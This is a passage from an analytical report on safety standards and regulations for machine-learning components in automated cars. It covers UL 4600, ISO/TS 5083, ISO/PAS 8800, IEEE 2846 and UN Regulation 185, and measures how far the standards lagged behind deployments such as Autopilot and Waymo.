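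The third premise holds for obvious goals such as not hitting pedestrians, but removing the driver also made people notice results they had taken for granted. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with San Francisco's fire department, often without a crash. Drivers usually move out of the way of a fire engine, so nobody had needed to write that down as a goal for the car. UL 4600 has an advantage here because it counts damage to property and the environment as losses, while ISO 26262 counts only harm to people. Koopman and Widen still think UL 4600's definitions need to be broader.

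The fourth premise is the weakest. Setting "detect pedestrians" as a goal does not provide a way to show that a trained model achieves it. A goal-based clause can stay in force for decades while nobody knows how to satisfy it convincingly. Prescriptive requirements go out of date sooner, but they give a small company a method to follow, and outsiders can easily check whether the company followed it.

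### Testing the argument on end-to-end driving

End-to-end driving is a good test of UL 4600 because it removes the boundary between perceiving and deciding. For example, a developer might want to use the standard for a driverless taxi whose single network produces a driving path but no list of objects.

| Requirement or indicator | Does it still apply? |
| --- | --- |
| Argue that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe | Unchanged |
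| Justify what the operational design domain excludes | Unchanged |
| Consider faulty, incomplete or biased training data | Unchanged, though the data may be recordings of human driving |
| Support each software update with evidence | Unchanged, though retraining may affect all of the driving |
| Monitor behaviour, such as distance kept from pedestrians | Unchanged |
| Give false negative and false positive rates for perception | Not as written, because there are no detections to count |
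| Meet the requirements on object tracking | Probably not as written, because the network may not track objects explicitly |

Most of UL 4600's clauses state goals without prescribing a method, but those written most directly for perception do not. The standard is more neutral about sensors than about software design. UL explains that the developer may use any sensors but must argue that the vehicle will detect and classify the relevant objects. Requiring classification favors some software designs over others, because an end-to-end network could avoid a pedestrian without classifying her as one.

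The developer could respond to this in two ways. Koopman's FAQ says that a safety case may leave out topics that do not apply to a vehicle, so the developer could argue that perception error rates are irrelevant and instead test whether the taxi avoids people. It could also train the network to produce a list of objects as an extra output and measure the errors in that list. Those measurements would be weak evidence about safety if the network's driving did not depend on the list.

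In the first scenario, the safety case for pedestrians also becomes less informative. The claims "detects", "manoeuvres" and "stops" merge into a single claim that the taxi avoids people, supported by tests of the complete taxi. The goal still applies after the change in technology, but it is harder to check, because an assessor who doubted the result would have no separate detection claim to examine.

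For now the test is partly hypothetical, because UL 4600 does not cover systems that require a driver to supervise, and the end-to-end systems that Tesla, XPeng and Li Auto released in 2024 all do.

### Who decides what is safe enough, and who checks?

UL 4600 sets no limit on acceptable risk. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, and "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall risk determined in the safety case (quoted in Koopman and Widen). The developer writes the safety case and so decides what "safe" means. Two companies could conform while one permitted ten times as many deaths per mile as the other. The stricter company would also need about ten times as many miles without a death to prove its claim, which gives developers a reason to choose a looser limit.

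UL replies that how much risk society should accept is a question of law, policy and ethics, which it lists as outside the standard's scope. Leaving that question to others is reasonable, since a committee that includes developers is poorly placed to decide how many deaths are acceptable. A regulator could set the limit, and the UN regulation adopted in June 2026 already relies on safety cases. Where no regulator has set one, conformity shows that a company has argued for its own target, which may be lenient.

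A second objection is that a standard that states goals demands more of the assessor. To judge the fragment about rain capes, an assessor would have to notice that one summer's recordings do not represent a year. That takes knowledge of statistics, machine learning and the streets in question, much more than is needed to check that a company ran a prescribed test. An assessor employed by the developer may also hesitate to delay a launch.

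The second edition partly addressed this by requiring the assessor to examine the substance of the case. UL, which sells third-party assessments, describes a trusted third party as crucial. Safety performance indicators also help, because a poor result in service can expose a mistake the assessor missed. But developers can keep both the safety case and the assessment private, so outsiders cannot tell which assessors are strict.

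The people who write a safety case usually want the vehicle approved, and they may stop looking once they have enough favourable evidence. The standard's definition calls for a case that is "compelling" as well as valid. The prompts help because they raise awkward subjects that the developer did not choose, but they cannot cover everything, and UL calls the lists non-exhaustive. Koopman and Widen describe a crash in which a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked its front half, ignored its back half and drove into it. A developer could go through a long list of questions about object tracking without thinking of that failure.

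Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, deals with one-sided arguments more directly. Its users record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and must resolve each one. Chen and colleagues explain that the aim is to reach a point where no credible new information would change the judgement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that the method also treats evidence in terms of probability, but is not a standard. A developer could still record only the defeaters that are easy to resolve, so the method works best when someone with no stake in the launch can add others.

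## Industry white papers that became standards

UL 4600 began with a proposal from one company. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the same subject, began as a white paper that eleven companies, most of them carmakers or their suppliers, published in July 2019. ISO turned the paper into a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, 17 months later. It took another 52 months to turn the report into the specification, which it published in April 2025. The white paper included advice on neural networks, a subject ISO still treated as optional guidance in the 2025 specification.

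### What the companies agreed on

In *Safety First for Automated Driving*, Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019) describe how to design and test cars at automation Levels 3 and 4. They worked for Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon, Intel and Volkswagen. According to slides from the same project, also called *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019), 60 specialists started work in autumn 2018 and had 157 pages ready by the following July.

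The paper opens with twelve principles. For example, a car must bring itself to a minimal-risk condition if the driver ignores a request to take over, and must record data about incidents. The companies took these principles mainly from public authorities and consumer associations, so outsiders had some influence on the content, though none of them wrote it.

The overall goal is a "positive risk balance", meaning that the automated car does less harm than the average human driver. A German government ethics commission had recommended this in 2017. Wood and colleagues report one fatal crash per 661 million kilometres on German motorways, so a fleet would need to drive about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is safer. They want to compare automated cars with human drivers within the same operational design domain. They set no numerical target, though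 co-author Michael O'Brien of the mapping company HERE told HERE (2019) that automated cars should be at least twice as safe as human drivers.

The paper was not binding. Each company reserved the right to use whatever standards it chose, and the group said it was not setting a minimum or maximum standard.

### The appendix on neural networks

Wood and colleagues wrote that existing standards had no solution for assuring the safety of AI, and offered about 15 pages on deep neural networks. They divided development into four steps, each of which produces evidence for the safety case, and used an object detector as their example.

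| Step | What the developer does | Evidence it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define | Sets the operating conditions, the types of object and the required detection rate | Specifications for data, labels and performance |
| Specify | Collects enough pedestrians at night and in bad weather; decides whether a Segway rider is a "person" or a "cyclist" | A labelled dataset and a report on its quality |
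| Develop and evaluate | Trains the network, looks for failures, adds data and retrains | Records of the training settings and test results |
| Deploy and monitor | Checks whether what the cars encounter is drifting away from the training data | Monitoring reports |

Wood and colleagues suggest adding safety terms to a network's "loss", the number that training is meant to reduce, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. An ordinary loss might penalise a missed child no more than a missed parked car. Whether or not the loss includes safety terms, they want developers to test the trained network against the safety requirements. They also warn that shrinking a network to fit the car's computer can make it less robust, so developers have to keep measuring its safety as they shrink it.

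Despite its broader title, the appendix covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers, and excludes end-to-end driving. For clarity, it recommends a modular design in which the neural network is one software component among others. The white paper also leaves out driver assistance systems, which contain most of the learned components already on the road.

### What ISO kept, dropped and added

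The project applied to ISO on 4 September 2019, two months after publishing the white paper. ISO published the technical report, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems*, on 2 December 2020.

| | White paper (2019) | ISO/TR 4804 (2020) | ISO/TS 5083 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 157 pages | 111 pages | 158 pages |
| Safety goal | Do better than the average human driver | The same, and avoid unreasonable risk | Meet risk acceptance criteria that the developer defines |
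| Force | None | Guidance | Requirements for anyone who claims to follow it |
| Safety principles | Twelve, as the foundation | Kept, with an informative annex | Kept, with an informative annex |
| Neural networks | Appendix, about 15 pages | Informative annex, about 12 pages | Informative annex on AI, about 17 pages |

The technical report stayed close to the white paper. ISO kept the appendix on neural networks under the same title and added an annex listing proposed standards.

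ISO's 2025 specification, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, changed much more. The white paper had listed capabilities for the car and the design elements that provide them. The specification presents these, along with the numerical comparison of risks, as "example solutions", which a developer may ignore. ISO added requirements on design, testing and operation after sale, and a structure for the safety case. The specification also covers matters outside the car, such as user training and instructions for emergency crews.

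The main change for learned components was that ISO retitled the annex to cover artificial intelligence in general, but the annex remained informative. ISO's final draft, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), also has no normative references, which are other documents that a developer must apply. A company could therefore conform to the draft without meeting the requirements on training data in ISO/PAS 8800. Those requirements came from a different working group, five years and five months after the white paper raised the subject.

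### Why the second step took three times as long

ISO began work on the specification on 11 December 2020, nine days after the technical report came out, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, an entry in the German standards body's project list. The final draft is dated 5 November 2024. ISO therefore spent nearly 47 of the 52 months writing and revising the text, and less than six on the final vote and publication.

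The first step was easier because the companies brought ISO a finished text and because a technical report cannot contain requirements. A company that disliked a passage could let it through and ignore it later.

In 2019 O'Brien said the next stage would begin the work on standards "against which we can be held to account". Companies have more reason to argue over a sentence when an assessor may later hold them to it. More companies were also involved. Martin, then the BMW executive in charge of automated driving, wrote in *Wanted* (2021) that experts from more than 50 manufacturers and suppliers were working on the specification.

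BSI's *ISO/NP TS 5083 Road vehicles -- Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving* describes the proposed document as an overview and guidance to harmonise the approaches companies already used. By 2025 ISO had completely revised the scope, and the document set requirements.

In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, David Ward of the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, which led the British delegation, credits "extensive collaboration" between carmakers, suppliers and regulators but does not explain why the specification took so long. Writing requirements cannot be the whole explanation, because the UL 4600 panel published requirements within two years of the first conversation. The size of the ISO group probably accounts for some of the difference. Competing work may account for more, since the same subcommittee was also finishing ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 during those years.

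### How Mobileye's model became a list of assumptions

In 2017 Mobileye, by then a subsidiary of the chipmaker Intel, published a mathematical model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (Weast, 2020) summarises it in five rules. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

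Intel took RSS to IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, and Weast, an Intel engineer, chaired the working group. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* describes the original plan to develop a formal model of driving decisions, starting from RSS, and a test of conformity. Formal rules were attractive because engineers could check them mathematically, whereas a system that relied entirely on deep learning would need perhaps millions of miles of testing.

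The plan changed at the first meeting, which Intel hosted in January 2020. Nvidia presented a competing model. Mobileye's chief executive had accused Nvidia of copying it from RSS. Both companies declared patents or pending patents. According to the minutes (IEEE, 2020), the group then considered a proposal to agree on assumptions about other road users without adopting anyone's model.

IEEE published roughly this as a standard, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It requires developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions in each of several traffic scenarios, such as how hard the car in front might brake. These assumptions affect how much distance a car must keep. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one behind reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 90 metres to stop. If the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared,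 it stops in 56 metres, so the gap must be at least 34 metres. If the front car can brake at 10, the gap must be at least 45 metres.

IEEE 2846 doesn't supply the 8 or the 10. In IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, Weast says that regulators should set the values, as they set speed limits. The standard also excludes perception errors, according to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*. Keeping the correct gap depends on detecting the car in front, so IEEE 2846 contributes little to assuring learned perception.

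### The consortium's shorter papers

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids some of these arguments by staying small and choosing narrow subjects. It formed under SAE International in April 2019 and in November released its first best practice, on choosing and training the people who sit in test cars, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019) reported. In December 2020, 20 months after the consortium formed, SAE International (2020) rewrote its guidance on road tests to include the consortium's text and upgraded that guidance from an information report to a recommended practice.

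SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024) attributes this speed to the group's size. AutoVision News (2023) listed ten core members, all companies that develop, build or operate automated vehicles, including Waymo, Cruise and General Motors. The consortium has since covered safety thresholds based on human driving and, in August 2026, the training of staff who assist driverless cars remotely. Rules for test drivers are much easier to agree on than a way to prove that a neural network is safe, so the consortium's record is weak evidence of how fast the same method would work for learned components.

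### Who could change the drafts

The main arguments for industry drafts are timing and knowledge. The white paper came out 15 months before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, when ISO had nothing comparable for Levels 3 and 4. The companies also knew things outsiders could not easily find out, such as how compressing a network affects it. Waiting for the full specification would have left developers without this advice until four and a half years after Waymo's opening.

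However, whoever writes first largely decides what the later discussion is about. Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars* (2019) reported the week the white paper came out that several groups were publishing proposals, each hoping the industry would follow its lead. The companies behind the white paper chose to limit it to Levels 3 and 4, and ISO still had the same limits in 2025. BMW also kept a leading role. It led the ISO project, and one of its managers convened the working group for the first two years, according to a speaker's biography from the US Transportation Research Board (TRB, 2023).

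Outsiders had opportunities to give input. BSI invited public comments on the proposal in Britain, in addition to ISO's usual ballots. In September 2021, ISO presented the project to the UN working party on automated vehicles, which welcomed future updates (ISO, 2021). But Martin's list of contributors to the ISO work consists mostly of carmakers and suppliers, with a few testing and research bodies, one university, and no consumer groups or national regulators. Ward says regulators took part in the collaboration, but he doesn't name anything they changed.

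The IEEE group's membership narrowed. It had about 30 organisations when it finished the standard, including NIST, the US government's standards institute. By May 2026, IEEE (2026) listed eight active voting members, all companies, and neither Intel nor Mobileye was among them. Regulators attended occasionally as observers. The US road safety regulator knows somewhat more about the consortium's work, because it sees each best practice before publication and can comment on it, according to SAE Update (2024).

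In the IEEE case, an industry draft changed a great deal under pressure from a competitor, Nvidia, which had a strong reason to stop a rival's patented model from becoming the standard. Competitors have much less reason to object to terms that suit them all, such as acceptance criteria that each developer defines for itself, or the clause in ISO/TS 5083 that exempts systems already in use or development. According to the proposal for that specification, following it would also give evidence of an accepted state of the art, which could help any of the companies defend itself after a crash. A consumer group would be more likely to challenge such terms, and the panel that voted on UL 4600 included one, the Center for Auto Safety.

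## Measuring the delay from committee records

Each lag is the time from a named deployment to the publication of a named standards document. The deployments are the launches of Volvo's S60, Tesla's Autopilot, Waymo's public driverless service and version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Lags are in calendar months, ignoring the day, so they can differ by one from a count of completed months. A negative lag means the document came out before the deployment.

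| Document | Published | From the S60 (May 2010) | From Autopilot (October 2015) | From Waymo's opening (October 2020) | From version 12 (January 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 21448, with an annex on training | January 2019 | 104 | 39 | (−21) | −60 |
| UL 4600 | April 2020 | (119) | (54) | −6 | (−45) |
| ISO/TR 4804 | December 2020 | (127) | (62) | 2 | (−37) |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | 145 | 80 | 20 | −19 |
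| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | 175 | 110 | 50 | 11 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | (179) | (114) | 54 | (15) |
| ISO 8800, Parts 1 and 2 | October 2029 (estimate) | 233 | 168 | 108 | 69 |

Parentheses mark pairs in which the document was not written for that kind of system.

ISO published its first annex on training 39 months after Autopilot launched, and it published ISO/PAS 8800 after 110 months. A defender of the committees could cite the first figure, and a critic could cite the second, which is almost three times as long. The choice of start date matters even more, because moving it from Waymo's opening back to the S60 adds 125 months to every row, while moving the end date from the annex to ISO/PAS 8800 adds 71.

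### Which figures are fair

Matching each document to the systems it covers rules out some of the figures. UL 4600 came out 54 months after Autopilot, but it does not cover systems that a driver must supervise, so that interval does not measure a delay for Tesla's customers. For driverless taxis, UL 4600 came out six months before Waymo opened its service. This was the best timing of any standard, but it applied to only a few hundred vehicles when Waymo opened. The millions of ordinary cars with learned perception were covered only later, by ISO.

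How much a document must contain to end the delay is also debatable. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the 2019 PAS as a response to industry's growing need for a safety standard suited to machine learning. That description supports the 39-month figure, but the PAS's annex on training was short and optional. ISO 21448, which came at 80 months, required developers to deal with the consequences of a detector's errors. ISO first set requirements for training data in ISO/PAS 8800, at 110 months, so that is the fairest single figure for how long driver assistance went without a standard for assuring a learned component.

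The S60 gives a longer lag of 175 months. One reason to use it is that the car could brake without waiting for its driver. However, its detector very probably used machine learning, but this isn't certain. The car also went on sale 18 months before ISO published ISO 26262, so some of the lag reflects a general shortage of standards for car software. The 175-month figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit.

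Publication is also an imperfect end event, because engineers can often read a standard before it comes out. ISO opened the vote on its enquiry draft of ISO 21448 on 20 January 2021. That draft was 169 pages long, compared with 181 for the final version. Counting to the draft instead of publication shortens the lag after Autopilot from 80 months to 63.

However, a new standard may not apply to cars already in development. The third-edition draft of ISO 26262 exempts systems released or under development before its publication, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2026). Mobileye says five to seven years pass between its first meeting with a carmaker and a car entering production, so such an exemption could delay a standard's effect by several years.

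### Waiting for a project, then drafting it

ISO registered the ISO/PAS 8800 project on 10 September 2021, according to both ISO and DIN records. The 110 months since Autopilot therefore consist of 71 months of waiting and 39 of drafting. The other documents' start dates are less certain because a group may begin writing before anyone registers a project.

| Document | Start of the project | Waiting since Autopilot | Drafting | Larger part |
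| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | February 2017 or earlier (dated working draft) | 16 at most | 23 at least | Drafting |
| UL 4600 | April 2018 (first discussion) | 30 | 24 | Waiting |
| ISO/TR 4804 | September 2019 (application to ISO) | 47 | 15 | Waiting |
| ISO 21448 | February 2019 (inferred from its due date) | 40 | 40 | Equal |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | September 2021 (registration) | 71 | 39 | Waiting |
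| ISO/TS 5083 | December 2020 (registration) | 62 | 52 | Waiting |

The start date for ISO 21448 has to be inferred. ISO set a due date of 21 February 2022 for the project and published the standard that June. If ISO allowed 36 months, one of its normal development times, the project began in February 2019, the month after the PAS came out. But the standard built on the PAS, and work on that began earlier. *Development of the 2nd Edition of the ISO 26262* (Griessnig and Schnellbach, 2017) cites a working draft of the PAS dated 24 February 2017. Counting from that draft, the committee waited at most 16 months after Autopilot's release and spent at least 64 months on the PAS and the standard. It may not have been writing about machine learning all that time, since the 2017 draft may have had no annex on training.

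ISO/PAS 8800 has a firmer start date, but ISO had probably extended its deadline. The listed due date, 10 June 2025, is 45 months after registration, nine more than the 36-month track allows. Measured against that date, the committee appears to have finished six months early.

Some work took place during the waiting period. According to ISO, the original proposal for ISO/PAS 8800 aimed to reconcile ideas from the annexes of ISO 21448 and ISO/TR 4804, and to build on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on AI and functional safety that was still unfinished. If work specifically on ISO/PAS 8800 began more than 16 months before registration, drafting took longer than waiting. Counting earlier work as drafting also changes the result for ISO/TS 5083. Its text derives from the industry white paper, which the companies began in autumn 2018, according to vbw's *Safety for Automated Driving* (2019).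 Counting from October 2018 gives 36 months of waiting and 78 of drafting.

The split between waiting and drafting also depends on the starting event, because a later start shortens the waiting but not the drafting. ISO registered ISO/TS 5083 two months after Waymo's opening and ISO/PAS 8800 after 11 months, so most of the ISO lag for driverless taxis was drafting. The complaint that committees started late is therefore much stronger for driver assistance than for driverless taxis.

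A committee may not take up a new subject even when it is already revising a standard. The second edition of ISO 26262 was probably under way when Autopilot arrived, since the catalogue entry for its Part 2 (ISO, 2018) has a link, dated 5 November 2015, to the first edition. That was three weeks after Autopilot's launch. Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design* reports that the committee had enquiry drafts in September 2016 and planned to publish in January 2018. ISO published the second edition in December 2018, 11 months late and 38 months after Autopilot's launch, and machine learning was not among the main changes.

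Salay and colleagues published their list of the standard's gaps only in 2017, when the enquiry drafts already existed. Adding a new subject at that point would probably have meant reopening much of Part 6. The next chance came with the third edition, and DIN dates the start of work on that edition's Part 6 to 21 October 2024. Missing one revision of ISO 26262 therefore caused a much longer delay than writing a few pages on machine learning would have.

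### Would an earlier standard have helped?

If ISO had registered a project on AI in November 2015 and finished it in the same 39 months, the resulting document would have come out in February 2019, almost six years before ISO/PAS 8800. The dates don't show whether the earlier document would have been any good.

The drafters would have had little research to work from. More was available by October 2019. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) describes proposals for adapting ISO 26262 to the training of models, their sensitivity and the design of test cases. Yet Ullrich and colleagues still judged the available methods inadequate in 2024. A detailed 2019 standard for object detectors might also have given companies false confidence, or tied them to methods they would soon want to replace. So some of the lag may have been time engineers needed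 to learn what to require.

This excuse is only partly valid. The UL 4600 panel wrote requirements for machine learning by April 2020 without solving the technical problem, partly by leaving the choice of method to developers. ISO could have done the same for driver assistance.

Publication dates also don't show what companies did without a standard. Some of the firms behind the 2019 white paper presumably already followed its advice on neural networks. Companies had also worked with ISO 26262 for years before it was published. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) credits industry with nearly 20 years of developing and implementing the standard, which had been published only 13 years earlier. If carmakers prepared for ISO/PAS 8800 in the same way, the 110-month lag overstates how far behind their practice was.

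The opposite error is also possible, because a company can adopt a standard without adopting good practice. HORIBA MIRA observes "tick box" mentalities among users of ISO 26262. The white paper is also weak evidence about firms that didn't take part, and its eleven companies did not include Tesla, which put learned detection into a widely sold steering system in 2015.

To find out how much the missing standards mattered, researchers would need companies' internal records from those years showing, for example, how they selected training data, which tests a new model had to pass, and how often a failed test stopped a release. Two carmakers facing the same 110-month lag could have had very different practices.

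### A full standard for AI in cars

ISO decided on 10 February 2026 to revise ISO/PAS 8800, 14 months after publishing it. The committee first tried to split it into parts that would each remain a PAS, and the February list of new work from ISO (2026) includes a proposal for Part 1. But on 3 March ISO received a proposal for Part 2 of a full International Standard, according to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026). Thirteen days later it abandoned the PAS proposal for Part 2, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026). It has also abandoned the PAS proposal for Part 1.

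ISO gives no reason in these entries. A plausible one is that a PAS has a limited life, so the committee would have had to convert the new parts later anyway. The first attempt added little delay, because it overlapped with the second. But the new route requires more agreement, because a full International Standard needs a larger majority than a PAS.

ISO registered the first two parts of the new standard, ISO 8800, on 7 October 2026. Part 1 will define terms and concepts (ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, 2026). Part 2 will set general requirements and a safety life cycle for any AI technology and any use in a car. ISO leaves the details for particular methods, including machine learning, to later parts.

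This arrangement should make it easier to add a new kind of AI without rewriting everything. But it also means the first two parts may contain less about training a detector than the PAS they are meant to replace. ISO/PAS 8800 expires in December 2030, after six years. If a part on machine learning takes 36 months from registration, ISO must register it by December 2027 to have it ready in time. Otherwise the committee would need another way to keep the present requirements on training data in force.

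Two technical reports, both begun on 2 June 2026, will support the work. They are DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The second could help developers choose measures and perhaps thresholds, though any numbers in a technical report would only be advice.

### When the work in progress might finish

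ISO's lists of new work show projects on 24-month and 36-month tracks. The 36-month track is the safer assumption for the vehicle safety standards, because another road-vehicle standard, on power transfer between electric vehicles and external circuits, was on that track in July 2026 (ISO, 2026).

| Project | Start | Latest recorded stage | End of a 36-month track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262, third edition | October 2024 (Part 6) | Comments closed on a second working draft of Part 1, March 2026 | October 2027 |
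| ISO 21448, second edition | October 2025 | Study of a working draft began, July 2026 | October 2028 |
| ISO/TS 5083, revision | December 2025 | Registered, December 2025 | December 2028 |
| Two technical reports on AI | June 2026 | Registered, June 2026 | June 2029 |
| ISO 8800, Parts 1 and 2 | October 2026 | Registered, October 2026 | October 2029 |

These are planning dates, and recent projects suggest they could slip by up to a year. ISO 21448 missed its due date by four months, and the second edition of ISO 26262 was 11 months behind its plan. A 24-month track would bring ISO 8800 forward to October 2028, but a one-year delay on the longer track would push it to October 2030, two months before ISO/PAS 8800 expires.

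The third edition of ISO 26262 will probably be published later than expected. HORIBA MIRA expected it in the last quarter of 2027, and UL expected it sometime that year, but in March 2026 the committee was still collecting comments on a second working draft of the vocabulary. The first edition of ISO 21448 took 17 months from the opening of its enquiry ballot to publication. At that speed, ISO would have had to open the ballot on the third edition of ISO 26262 by July 2026 to publish by the end of 2027. The second edition of ISO 26262 took longer, 27 months from its enquiry drafts to publication. If the ballot on the third edition opens in January 2027 and the process takes between 17 and 27 months, ISO will publish it between June 2028 and April 2029.

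The earlier record is also a reason for caution about ISO/TS 5083. On 1 December 2025, seven months after publication, ISO decided to revise it, and DIN lists the project as starting the same day. If the second edition takes 52 months, as the first did, it would appear in April 2030. The end of 2028 is still possible, because a revision is usually easier than a first edition when the committee already has a text.

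The revision of ISO 21448 has moved faster. DIN dates its start to 14 October 2025, the day ISO decided to revise the standard, and ISO had a working draft under study by 3 July 2026. A new edition in late 2028 or early 2029 would fit the normal track, with or without a four-month delay like the first edition's.

### The second clock, from end-to-end driving

For standards that deal with a single trained system that both perceives and decides, the delay is measured from Tesla's release of version 12 in January 2024. The choice of starting event matters less here than it did for learned perception, where it changed the result by more than ten years. Counting instead from the wider release in March, or from the releases by XPeng in May and Li Auto in October, shortens every delay by at most nine months.

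On the most generous reading, standards were ahead of end-to-end driving. ISO 21448 had covered the hazards of a supervised system for 19 months when Tesla released its software. ISO/PAS 8800 followed 11 months after the release. It formally applies to end-to-end systems, but its rules for perception fit poorly where a network produces no list of objects. ISO had registered the ISO/PAS 8800 project 28 months before Tesla's release, so the 11-month gap doesn't measure how quickly a committee can respond.

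A second, stricter measure of the delay is the time until a safety standard written with end-to-end driving in mind is published. None of the published documents qualifies, although Salay and colleagues had written about end-to-end systems as early as 2017. By December 2026, the delay on this measure had reached 35 months.

Requirements for end-to-end driving are most likely to appear in the ISO 8800 series. If its first two parts count as the response, ISO registered them 33 months after Tesla's release, less than half the 71 months between Autopilot and the registration of ISO/PAS 8800. If they are published in October 2029, the whole delay will be 69 months, compared with 110 for ISO/PAS 8800. This comparison probably makes the second response look too fast, because Part 2 will not be specific to any technology. The requirements would more naturally belong in a later part, which would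 be registered later and need its own drafting time.

Guidance could come sooner, because the two technical reports might cover end-to-end driving. ISO/TR 4804 took 15 months from application to publication. If the two reports took as long, they would be published in September 2027, 44 months after Tesla's release. That is five months longer than the wait between Autopilot and ISO's first two pages on training.

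## Regulations written before machine-learning standards were mature

ISO published its first requirements for training data 110 months after Autopilot's launch, but an approval authority cannot wait that long when a manufacturer asks to sell a car. From 2020 onwards, governments wrote rules for automated driving without a settled standard for the machine-learning components. These rules mostly set requirements for the whole vehicle and its manufacturer.

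### Three early approaches

The first UN regulation for Level 3 systems, UN Regulation 157, dates from 2020 (Naono, 2021). It covers cars that keep their lane without supervision, and at first it allowed this only up to 60 kilometres per hour. Japan brought automated driving systems under its vehicle safety standards slightly earlier, in April 2020, and approved the world's first Level 3 model that November, according to SIP-adus, the Japanese government's research programme on automated driving.

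The EU followed in August 2022 with rules for driverless vehicles, such as shuttles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the automated driving systems of these vehicles. It came out 28 months before ISO/PAS 8800.

The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the general safety standards, and NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026 the agency asked to renew this reporting for three years, with lighter requirements. A federal standard is hard to write because American law requires it to be objective enough for each manufacturer to check its own compliance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers, quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that the data, methods and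 metrics for such standards do not yet exist.

### What the June 2026 rules require

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted two versions of the same rules, UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 under the 1998 Agreement. A working group had been preparing them since 2019, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's blog post. The rules cover systems at Level 3 and above, while driver assistance remains under other rules, including UN Regulation 171 of 2024.

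The working group's Japanese co-chair told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on tests with a pass mark than on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and monitoring (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The last column of the table below gives invented examples for a driverless taxi that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians.

| Element | What the manufacturer must do | What it could mean for the detector |
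| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety management system | Run audited safety processes from development until the vehicles leave service | Auditors ask who decides that a retrained model is ready for release |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads | Engineers show that the detector treats simulated pedestrians much like real ones |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk | The company defends its claim that the test pedestrians resemble those on the taxi's routes |
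| In-service monitoring | Investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority | A collision at dusk leads to a report, and perhaps to new training images |

The rules call for three kinds of testing because each has a different weakness. A simulator can repeat a scene of a child running into the road ten thousand times, but the detector receives only computer-generated images. Track tests use the real camera, but with dummies and a limited set of scenes. Tests on public roads involve real people, but few dangerous moments. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible, and authorities may run their own tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the simulation requirements cover even the qualifications of individual staff.

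The required level of safety is much less precise. An automated driving system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", must not cause collisions, and must detect and respond to relevant objects. The draft GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Sidley. Under the draft guidance, the careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

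The choice of benchmark can greatly change how much evidence a manufacturer needs. RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death was for matching the average American driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or asleep. If a competent and careful driver had half the average death rate, a manufacturer would need 550 million miles. The Alliance objects that nobody can currently measure the competent and careful driver benchmark, and would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which doesn't specify a number either.

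The rules could eventually produce safety measurements through monitoring after sale. The European Commission has proposed adding indicators that warn of danger before a crash, and it tested some on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This indicator would help authorities notice that a fleet drives too close to other vehicles, but it would not show whether the detector or the planning software was at fault.

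### When the two regulations take effect

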